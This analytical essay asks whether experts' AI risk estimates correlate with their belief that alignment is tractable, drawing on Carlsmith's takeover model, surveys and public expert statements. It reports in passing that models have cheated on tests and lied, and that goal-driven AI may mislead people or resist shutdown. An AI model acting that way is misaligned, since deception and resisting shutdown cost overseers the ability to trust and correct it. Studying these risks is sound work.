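A person can give a low risk estimate without trusting the safeguards. In one recorded call, a sceptic called Blake said that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that he wasn't sure anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley, from the concerned group, largely agreed and couldn't understand why Blake still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley attributed about 95% of his estimate to two unsolved alignment problems, and thought humanity had roughly even odds if nobody solved them. Blake thought the future was so complicated that most of the ways it could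 go wouldn't end in extinction. They disagreed about what happens if alignment fails, so they could hold almost identical views on tractability and still give very different risk estimates.

The gap between the two camps' risk estimates also depends on the time limit. When participants considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is concerns when it will become dangerous. Over the longer period, the camps differ little on severity, which leaves little for their views on tractability to correlate with.

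The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began monthly surveys of more than 300 experts in June 2025, may provide a larger source of data. Its first three rounds covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, not alignment or ways to reduce the risk, but its organisers planned to cover AI safety in later rounds.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Asking people to split the risk into steps also makes them show their reasoning. In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an AI takeover by 2070 from the probabilities of six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

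| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically in the world | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
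| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The third step concerns how hard alignment is, not how much extra research would help. The fourth and fifth depend partly on how well people notice and correct failures, so the total also reflects views about society's response.

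The total includes the alignment step, so anyone who rates alignment as harder gets a higher total unless their other answers offset it. If people's answers to the six steps were unrelated to each other and varied equally on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the third step (alignment) and the total, both on that scale, would be 1/√6, or about 0.41. It would rise to 0.67 if people disagreed twice as widely about alignment as about each of the other steps.

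The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for each step. A correlation of 0.4 or even 0.6 between their alignment step and their total would not show that their beliefs are related, because the total is calculated by multiplying the steps together. A fairer test is to divide each reviewer's total by their alignment step and check whether the result also rises with that step. If it does, reviewers who think alignment is hard are also more pessimistic about the other steps, which would fit the general outlook suggested by the persuasion tournament. But with only about ten reviewers, the correlation would have to be above roughly 0.63 to be statistically significant.

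The estimate for the alignment step is also unlikely to explain the most extreme totals by itself. One reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, put the total risk at 0.00002%, about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's original figure. Cutting the alignment step from 40% to 1% would lower the total by only a factor of 40.

The choice of steps can also produce a correlation by itself. The sceptics in the paired study argued that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while some concerned participants replied that many things must go right for it to survive. If there are six independent steps, one of which concerns alignment, and each has a 70% chance, the result depends on what the steps lead to. If a catastrophe requires all six, the risk is 12%, and solving alignment removes all of it. If *survival* requires all six, the risk is 88%, and guaranteeing success at alignment lowers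 it only to 83%. People who think in the second way will therefore report a higher risk and less benefit from solving alignment. The concerned forecasters' estimates don't follow this pattern, though, since their median would fall to 2% if alignment were solved.

### A Harvard audience before and after

A before-and-after survey can show whether worry about AI and support for action on it rise together. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him before the audience asked questions.

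Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the average estimated probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The risk question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The answers are therefore closer to estimates of business-as-usual risk than most p(doom) estimates are, and they depend less on people's hopes for regulation.

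Both averages went up, but this doesn't show that the same people changed both answers. Only 35 of the 89 changed their answer on risk. About 11 more people strongly agreed about priority after the event than before, and all of them could have been among the 54 whose risk estimate stayed the same. Kestin and Soares report no correlation between the two changes. Nearly everyone already agreed about priority, so that answer also had little room to move.

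Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence about tractability, since people may call a risk a priority because it is severe. The audience wasn't a sample of experts either. Its members had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only ten described their knowledge as expert level. None of those ten raised their risk estimate after the event, and two lowered it.

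## What prominent experts say in public

Participants in forecasting studies are mostly anonymous, but prominent experts speak under their own names, often about both how dangerous AI is and what could reduce the danger. Readers can therefore compare an expert's two judgements and follow them over time. These experts rarely say how much a given amount of extra effort would achieve, so this section uses proxies for tractability. For technical tractability, the proxy is whether an expert thinks researchers can make advanced AI safe. For political tractability, it is whether the expert thinks governments or companies could usefully slow or regulate AI.

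The table covers people who build AI or study its risks and have taken a public position on at least two of three questions: how large the risk is, what research can do about it, and what politics can do about it. A blank means no clear statement turned up. The list deliberately includes contrasting views, so the number of people with each combination doesn't show how common that combination is among experts.

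| Expert | Stated risk | Technical tractability | Political tractability | Employer or affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade (Sep 2026) | Current models "pretty well aligned" (Nov 2025); no plan yet for superintelligence (Sep 2026) | | Anthropic |
| Yoshua Bengio | No figure; even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable (May 2026) | "Very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible (Jan 2026) | Humanity has managed catastrophic risks before (Sep 2026) | Université de Montréal; LawZero |
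| Paul Christiano | 4% within a year, 15% within three years, apparently for irreversible loss of control (Sep 2026) | Alignment is still difficult, but AI companies could do a lot to reduce the risk (Sep 2026) | Acceptable risk requires international coordination (Sep 2026) | OpenAI Foundation (board) |
| Ryan Greenblatt | AI takeover: 75% with almost no dedicated effort, 7% with about ten years for research (2025) | Risk depends strongly on effort | Only close cooperation between governments could secure the ten years | Redwood Research |
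| Jan Leike | | Looks increasingly solvable but isn't solved (Jan 2026) | The tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist yet (Jul 2026) | Anthropic |
| David Dalrymple | Under 5%, outcome not defined (mid-2026) | Recent models are becoming wise (mid-2026) | An agreed slowdown is no longer viable (mid-2026) | Formerly ARIA |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% for human extinction (quoted Sep 2026) | | Supports an international regulator (Oct 2026) | University of Toronto |
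| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's (Aug 2025) | Very low on present methods | Aggressive enough policy can avert catastrophe | MIRI |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% or more if anyone builds superintelligence (Sep 2026) | Control is impossible | Not building it is very easy | University of Louisville |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | About 1% for a catastrophic AI takeover (2023) | AI is easy to control (2023) | A pause would probably backfire (Belrose, 2023) | EleutherAI; Oregon State University (in 2023) |
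| Yann LeCun | Today's systems pose no catastrophic risk (reported Jan 2026) | Engineers can build in guardrails | | New York University; AMI Labs |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Decline to give a probability (Apr 2025) | Extra money does more for control than for alignment (Sep 2026) | Many sensible policies are available (Sep 2026); drastic ones could make things worse (Apr 2025) | Princeton University |

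Some experts who worry about AI risk are hopeful about alignment and others are doubtful, and the same is true of experts who don't worry. Thinking the risk is high therefore doesn't commit an expert to either view of alignment, though some combinations of views may be much more common than others.

### A resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within two days.

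Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but admit their fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed replies from two of his colleagues who had stayed. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and gave his estimate of over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad.

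The replies confirm that some senior staff hold high severity estimates, but two people are too few to show how common such estimates are. The only comment on tractability in the exchange is Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet, which many readers probably took as a sign of hopelessness.

In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport wrote that such warnings aren't new, and recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That is a reason to distrust the dates insiders give, but not to doubt that they believe what they say. Coxon at least gave something up by leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

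### Experts who see great danger and a way out

Hubinger describes the difficulty of alignment with a scale that his colleague Chris Olah drew up. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, a notoriously hard question in theoretical computer science. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considers the Apollo level still very possible but is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. Apollo was hard but succeeded through enormous effort, so extra work might matter most if alignment is about that hard.

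He also lists research that he thinks would help, such as building misaligned models to practise on and looking inside models for signs of deception that their behaviour doesn't reveal. He wants AI to do much of this research eventually, but warns that if people leave the hard parts until then, companies racing each other may not have enough time for them. This suggests that he rates technical tractability fairly high, though he doesn't give a number.

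Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, is much more specific about the solution. He founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain the world without goals of its own. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, describes his reasoning. Companies train today's leading models to achieve results, and a system that pursues results may learn to mislead people or resist being switched off. A system that only makes honest predictions would have no such reason to deceive, and engineers could use it to check more autonomous AIs. LawZero announced a mathematical version of this argument in July 2026, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

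Bengio told Goldman he was increasingly confident that researchers could do this "in a reasonable number of years". He conceded that few others who worry about catastrophic risk share this view. He also doesn't think a technical solution is enough, since people could use even a safe system to dominate others. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons.

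Yoshua Bengio ranks among the most worried experts more because of his tone than because of any estimate. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he called "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" unacceptable. Someone with that attitude could campaign just as hard at a p(doom) of 2% as at 50%, so how strongly an expert warns about AI is a poor guide to how severe they think the risk is.

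Leike is the most optimistic of the Anthropic researchers in the table. The subtitle of *Alignment is not solved* adds that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. That AI could then work out how to align a superintelligence. Human researchers could check its work, in his view, because it would be at their level and in their own field.

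A reader replied that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. People might not notice those mistakes if they were subtle errors of judgement throughout the research. This is a serious problem for Leike's plan, and it would get worse as the AI did more of the work.

### Experts who see great danger and no technical way out yet

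MIRI's position resembles Yampolskiy's but leaves room for better alignment methods later, whereas Yampolskiy thinks no method will ever work. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". People who hold these two positions would probably agree about whether another hundred researchers could help in the next five years, but disagree about whether a fifty-year halt would be worth using for research.

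Bensinger and colleagues also maintain that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. Taken literally, that is close to true by definition, because a policy aggressive enough to stop everyone from building superintelligence would also stop it from killing anyone. But political tractability also depends on whether governments would adopt such a policy, and the essay describes them as caught off guard by the pace of AI. Yampolskiy's remark that not building something is very easy leaves out the same problem, since refraining is easy for one person but much harder for several rival companies and countries.

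### Experts who see little danger

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope made the best-known case that alignment is easy. They argued that developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network and rerun its training as often as they like, which nobody can do with a child or an employee. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, largely because they think AI is easy to control. Their views therefore fit a negative correlation between severity and tractability, if tractability means how easy the problem is. Either of them may have changed their mind since, particularly after the incidents of 2026.

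Garriga-Alonso has made a newer argument for a similar conclusion. Transformer reports his view that alignment is proving easier than people feared because they "can fail at it many times" and recover. He thinks new models are so expensive and improve so gradually that none will suddenly be powerful enough to take over, so developers can learn from each failure.

LeCun fits this group only partly. He has argued for years that engineers will build guardrails into AI and refine them step by step, as they did to make jet engines safe. But Goldman reports the view that *today's* systems don't pose catastrophic risks, which someone could hold just because those systems are too limited. In that case, the low estimate would not be evidence of how easy LeCun thinks alignment is.

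Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are calmer than most of the field but doubt that alignment is the answer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they declined to put a probability on catastrophe and argued for resilience, or society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they apply this thinking to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar events. They think that alignment alone can't prevent such incidents and that extra money would probably achieve more if spent on control, meaning security measures that limit what AI agents can do.

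This is one of the few public statements about the value of *extra* effort, which is part of the definition of tractability. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's growing abilities, but only with enough investment and the right policies. If a survey's tractability question covered only alignment, they would count as unworried and pessimistic, which would push the correlation upwards. They would count as fairly hopeful if the question covered all technical safety work, and that would push the correlation downwards.

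### A mathematician who hasn't made up his mind

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, isn't in the table because he doesn't consider himself an expert on AI risk. But *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) shows how someone can form a view about tractability before settling on a severity estimate. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had long avoided the subject, partly because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities.

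The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, announced he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026. As Gowers tells it, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably achieve far more than mathematicians could, at least in the short term. The case for the mathematics is that if it lowered the probability of extinction by just 0.1 percentage points, it would save over eight million lives in expectation. That calculation is the same for someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with a p(doom) of 60%, provided both accept the 0.1-point reduction.

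### What 1,171 AI company employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that if AI takes over AI research, its abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of that process. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

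The "technical" tools in the statement are for slowing AI down, for instance by checking that everyone keeps to an agreement, not for aligning it. People who disagree about whether researchers can solve alignment could therefore all sign it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also signed. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he had written that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

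The statement is mixed evidence about political tractability. It describes the present situation as bleak, because the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. But the signatories would have had little reason to ask for these tools if they thought building them was impossible, so they seem to think that a coordinated slowdown is out of reach today and that extra effort could bring it closer. The statement doesn't address how likely governments are to agree to a slowdown, and it asks only for the option of one.

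The signatures are also weak evidence of how severe the signers think the risk is, and can't be used as a proxy for a high p(doom). Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google signed the same text but commented more mildly that if AI is going to be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately.

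Outside the companies, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Their call doesn't show whether they expect one to be created.

### Why the table can't give a correlation

If each entry in the table were coded as high or low, the resulting correlation would mostly reflect who is in the table. Adding two more people from MIRI would change it. A longer list of famous experts wouldn't solve this, because journalists and podcast hosts look for striking views. An engineer who gives AI a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and thinks research might help a bit is unlikely to appear on either list.

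The definitions differ too much for a ranking by severity. Dalrymple's figure of under 5% comes from The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, whose introduction also reports that he considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. If doom included any permanent loss of human power, the same beliefs would put his p(doom) at about 100%. (Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the introduction, and acknowledged a conflict of interest in presenting a guest who thinks well of it.)

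The same person can give different figures depending on what they are meant to express. According to Bensinger and colleagues, Hinton told the Financial Times that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, and said in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. Hinton has explained that his lower figures take into account that some colleagues are less worried.

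Employers can also affect what experts say in public. If Coxon is right that senior staff hide their fears from the press, the public severity estimates of people at AI companies are too low, and perhaps their doubts about alignment are missing too. Christiano published his warning in September 2026 as he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Readers of Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, disagreed about how his new role had affected his tone. One thought it was softer than it would otherwise have been and another still found it stark by his standards, though they could both be right.

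### When the same person changes their mind

Looking at how one person's estimates change over time avoids some of these problems. Suppose two experts have identical beliefs, but one defines doom more broadly, which triples all their estimates. One reports a risk of 10% and expects a research programme to reduce it by 2 percentage points, while the other reports 30% and expects a reduction of 6 points. Comparing them suggests that more worried people are more hopeful about research, even though the two agree. If new evidence then halves the risk without affecting what the programme would achieve, each expert's risk estimate will halve and their estimate of the programme's effect will stay the same. A person's profession, temperament and tendency to give high estimates also tend to change little from year to year.

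Such changes in experts' views are still imperfect evidence. A single event can change both beliefs, a new job can change what someone says about them, and people are more likely to announce a big change of mind than a small one. The few cases available can show which patterns occur, but not which is typical.

**Yoshua Bengio** has held at least three combinations of views. In an open letter to AI researchers in October 2026, Bengio (2026) recalled telling himself for years that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that others would find fixes in time. He told Goldman that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he became "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. His confidence in a solution had collapsed as his estimate of the severity rose, which fits a negative correlation between the two. By January 2026, his work at LawZero had raised his optimism "by a big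 margin".

Bengio's beliefs about severity and tractability seem to have stopped moving together later in 2026. LawZero published its mathematical argument in July, yet in September Bengio warned of an unprecedented threat and accused companies of offering "no convincing technical solutions" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He sounded no calmer in November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He may believe that a solution exists and that companies are racing ahead without it. The change may also partly reflect his audience, since the January interview coincided with the announcement of LawZero's board and the September speech was an appeal for governments to act.

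**David Dalrymple** has changed his view the most. His p(doom) fell from the seventies in 2022 to under 5% now, according to The Cognitive Revolution. He has probed each new model since GPT-2 for signs of wisdom, and says he started finding them in 2025, in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. He admits he can't pass this evidence on to others, and warns people not to change their minds just because he is so convinced.

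As Dalrymple's severity estimate fell, he grew more confident that AI will turn out aligned, but the possible benefit of further research shrank. In January 2026 he put the risk of extinction at 5–8%, assuming no more progress on alignment, so a perfect solution could lower it by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. When he put the risk at 40–50%, a solution could have lowered it by several times as much.

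His view of politics became gloomier over the same period. He thinks an agreed slowdown stopped being viable once China set out to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He also thinks the chance of a deal between the US and China disappeared because alignment was going well. This makes some sense, since governments that are less afraid of AI have less reason to restrain it. He came to see the risk as less severe as he grew more confident in alignment, even though he also came to see the political problem as less tractable.

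**Paul Christiano** became more worried, at least about the near future. In 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. He now gives 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three, which implies about 6% a year in the second and third years. Because these estimates cover different periods, they don't show whether his overall estimate went up. He attributes his increased worry to the speed of progress and the "continued difficulty" of alignment. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and Christiano thinks this could lead to superintelligence soon afterwards, making alignment harder as the stakes rise.

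He still thinks AI companies could do a lot on their own to improve matters, including by slowing down, and that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". So he is more worried about the near future and also believes that effort now would help a great deal, as in the argument from neglect.

**Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan** were much less worried to begin with, but their views shifted in a similar way. They now think they paid too little attention to the dangers of AI during development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks such as hacking. They have become more worried about those specific risks and now call for urgent investment in control.

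An expert's estimate of AI risk can fall for reasons unrelated to whether alignment research works. In early 2024, Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-training would create a catastrophic problem by itself. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because models had grown substantially and the problem still hadn't appeared. The change makes little difference to his overall worry, because he had given higher figures to two dangers from later stages of training, 10–15% for one and 20–25% for the other.

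Leike had more reason to credit the research. He became nervous in early 2025, when several new models cheated on tests or lied, and he wrote an internal memo about it. A year later, the success of simple interventions had made him more optimistic about alignment than ever.

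## Whether the pattern shows motivated reasoning

Leike became more hopeful about alignment while working for a company that sells AI, and Bengio became more hopeful while running a non-profit to develop his own solution. Each came to believe something that suited him, though both may have been following the evidence. Motivated reasoning means reaching a belief because it suits your interests, identity or comfort rather than because the evidence favours it. People on both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of it. To test the accusation, we need to know what pattern of beliefs each motive would produce, and whether unbiased experts would produce the same pattern anyway.

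### What each motive predicts

A safety researcher's job makes most sense if the risk is high and more work would reduce it. An employee of an AI developer and someone who would rather do nothing can both be comfortable believing that the risk is low. If they think it is high, the employee can still be comfortable believing that somebody can fix it, and the person who would rather do nothing can be comfortable believing that nobody can.

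To get predictions from this, suppose that each belief is either high or low, and that the evidence alone would spread people evenly over the four combinations. Suppose that everyone then rejects the combinations that make them uncomfortable, and that each group spreads evenly over the rest.

| Interest | Uncomfortable view | High severity | High tractability | Correlation within the group | Compared with safety staff |
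|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a job in AI safety | Anything except a high risk that more work would reduce | 100% | 100% | None, since everyone agrees | |
| Keeping a job at an AI developer | A high risk that nobody can fix | 33% | 67% | +0.5 | Lower on both, so positive |
| Doing nothing | A high risk that effort would reduce | 33% | 33% | −0.5 | Lower on both, so positive |

In a sample with equal numbers of all three groups, the overall correlation would be about +0.32. Real motives would shift people's beliefs only slightly, so all of these correlations would be weaker.

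The prediction for safety staff is the least certain. Those with the most to lose, such as people with no other career to go back to, might exaggerate both the severity of the risk and the tractability of alignment, which would produce a positive correlation. But a researcher who starts to doubt that the work helps might decide that the danger is even greater than they thought, so that a small chance of helping still justifies the job, which would produce a negative correlation. Because motivated reasoning could explain either result, it is hard to test with a single survey.

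Experts' incentives also depend on which kind of tractability a question covers. A developer's employee has an interest in believing that the company's researchers can solve alignment, but not that a government-ordered halt would work, since they could lose their job in a halt. MIRI's staff have the opposite interest, because MIRI calls for a halt. Hubinger both does safety research and works for a developer, so the only view that would suit neither role is that the risk is high and nothing can reduce it.

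### Liking or disliking AI as a whole

A bias can link the two estimates without self-interest. In a halo effect, a person's general impression of something, good or bad, affects how they rate each of its features. Most of the evidence for this effect in judgments about technology comes from research on how people judge risks and benefits.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, had 54 psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. Some students had as long as they liked, and others had about five seconds per rating. Students who rated an item as riskier tended to rate it as less beneficial. The correlation across students, averaged over the items, was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. Actual risks and benefits should, if anything, be positively correlated, because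 people rarely tolerate a dangerous technology unless it is useful. Finucane and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the affect heuristic, in which people consult their feelings about a thing and derive both ratings from them, especially when they have no time to think.

The correlation across the 23 items was much stronger. Even without time pressure, the items' average risk and average benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.75 (−0.62 without cigarettes and solar power, the two extreme cases). The students largely agreed about which things were both harmful and useless, but students who rated an item as riskier than the others did gave it nearly the same benefit rating. This is a good reason not to read the correlation across AI research areas as a correlation across experts.

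A second experiment tested cause and effect. Just over 200 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. A text about the safety of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though it didn't mention benefits. But when a text changed the rating it was about in the intended direction, the other rating moved as predicted in only 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%.

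*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the US and UK. Reading that a technology was dangerous lowered its benefit rating by about one point, and reading that it was safe raised it by about three-quarters of a point. Reading that it was very useful made it seem safer, but reading that it wasn't very useful didn't make it seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither study shows that feelings caused these changes, because people might have reasoned from one rating to the other.

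Benefits are different from tractability, but the text about nuclear safety is relevant to tractability because it suggested that safeguards work, describing government inspectors and plants built to resist accidents. If people judge AI in the same way, those who dislike it will tend to think that it is dangerous and that nobody can make it safe, which makes the correlation negative. A good impression of *safety research* would have the opposite effect, because people who admire the field will tend to think that it tackles a serious problem and makes progress.

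These participants weren't experts. AI researchers have usually had time to think about AI, so the weak correlation found without time pressure is probably the better guide to their beliefs. It also fits the finding by Bao, Calice and Brossard that 41% of AI scientists see both high risks and high benefits in AI.

### Experts have feelings and employers too

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which British toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items from bad to good. They then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would start to concern a regulator. For 95 of the 97 toxicologists, the worse a chemical seemed, the riskier they judged the exposure, even though all of the risks might be expected to look equally low at such doses. The median correlation between how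 good a chemical seemed and its judged risk was −0.50.

Some of that may be sound toxicology. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors et al., 1996) reports a survey of 312 members of the British Toxicology Society, in which only 32% agreed that carcinogens that damage DNA have a threshold dose below which they don't cause tumours. A toxicologist who thinks no dose of these carcinogens is safe has a good reason to rate a trace of benzene as riskier than a trace of aspirin.

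*The affect heuristic* also describes a study of financial analysts. If they thought well of an unfamiliar share, they expected a high return and a low risk. For familiar shares, they expected higher returns to come with higher risks. Nobody has experience aligning a superintelligence, so AI experts are more like analysts judging an unfamiliar share.

Surveys of toxicologists also provide some of the best evidence on whether employers influence expert judgement. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and found that those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities or government did. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, put many of the same questions to 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993, and the British survey followed in 1994.

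| Statement | Country | Industry: agreed | Universities: agreed | Government: agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | US | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| | Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| | Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | Canada | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| | Britain | 52% | 37% | 50% |

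Chance could explain the gap on cancer between industry and universities in Canada or in Britain taken alone, but the gaps in all three countries are in the same direction. We learn more by comparing responses to the two statements. British toxicologists in industry were more willing than academics to trust animal tests in general, but less willing to trust a test that had found cancer. Neil and colleagues found the same reversal in the US. People in industry seem to have held results to a stricter standard when those results could cost their employers money, as we would expect from motivated reasoning.

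But British toxicologists in government, who had no products to sell, showed a similar drop, from 50% to 35%. It is also reasonable to doubt animal tests for cancer in particular. Most British toxicologists (86%) thought these tests exaggerate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. People in industry had more experience of testing and may know its weaknesses better. Slovic and colleagues warn in both the Canadian and British reports that toxicologists with different employers also differ in too many other ways for a survey to isolate the cause.

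Canadian toxicologists who gave higher risk ratings, averaged over 38 hazards, were less likely to agree that chemical risks are adequately regulated (*r* = −0.29). The British survey found the same correlation with 29 hazards. If we measure tractability by confidence in existing safeguards, experts in another field show a modest negative correlation between beliefs about severity and tractability. But the part-whole link could produce this correlation without any bias.

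### Disliking the remedy

People sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014) with four studies, three of them about the environment. In one, 55% of Republicans agreed with climate science when the proposed solution was friendly to the free market, but only 22% when it was government regulation. In a study about crime, supporters of gun control showed the same kind of scepticism. Campbell told Duke Today that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem" (*Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014).

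Campbell and Kay compared people with different political views rather than experts, but AI experts also have political views, as well as careers to protect. Solution aversion depends on whether people like the remedy, not on whether it works, so its effect on the correlation depends on which remedy they have in mind. An AI company employee who thinks that only a halt to development would work has a reason to doubt the danger, while one who thinks more alignment research would be enough can admit the danger and keep the job. Among such employees, belief that the risk is severe should therefore correlate positively with belief that alignment is technically tractable. The bias could also inflate estimates of the risk, since someone who already wanted to restrict large technology companies may be too quick to accept that AI could kill everyone.

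Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed a related theory in 1992 to explain why frightening health campaigns sometimes fail. In Witte's model, people who recognise a serious threat then consider whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. They deal with the danger if they believe both, and otherwise deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the warning as manipulation. Researchers who have pooled the experiments disagree about how often people react in these defensive ways. Most of the experiments concern health, and the participants are mostly members of the public.

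If AI experts react in this way, those who despair of a solution will play down the danger, so few will say both that the risk is high and that alignment is intractable. This would make the correlation positive. The wish to do nothing has the opposite effect, because it gives people a reason to play down the danger when they think they could help. Gowers' admission that he avoided the subject partly for fear of moral responsibilities sounds more like this second motive.

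No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied both how dangerous a message makes AI sound and how much hope it offers. Field randomised which text respondents read, but not whether a given warning came with a remedy. The Harvard talk had no comparison group.

### When your own field comes out on top

Effective altruists call another warning sign "suspicious convergence". The usual example is an opera lover who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts, then tells a friend who cares only about human welfare that it is also the best way to improve welfare. Both claims could be true, but one option is rarely the best for two different goals. Even if what is good for the arts tends to be good for welfare, one of the many other ways to spend the money will probably do more for welfare.

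The most important research area is unlikely to also be the most tractable, even if the two qualities are correlated. As a rough calculation, suppose the importance and tractability of 100 areas are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The most important area will also be the most tractable only about one time in ten, compared with one time in a hundred if the correlation is zero. A safety researcher who ranks their own speciality first on both counts should therefore wonder whether they would have ranked it so highly if they had a different job. Finding some area that scores well on both, as nearly all of O'Brien's respondents did, is much less surprising.

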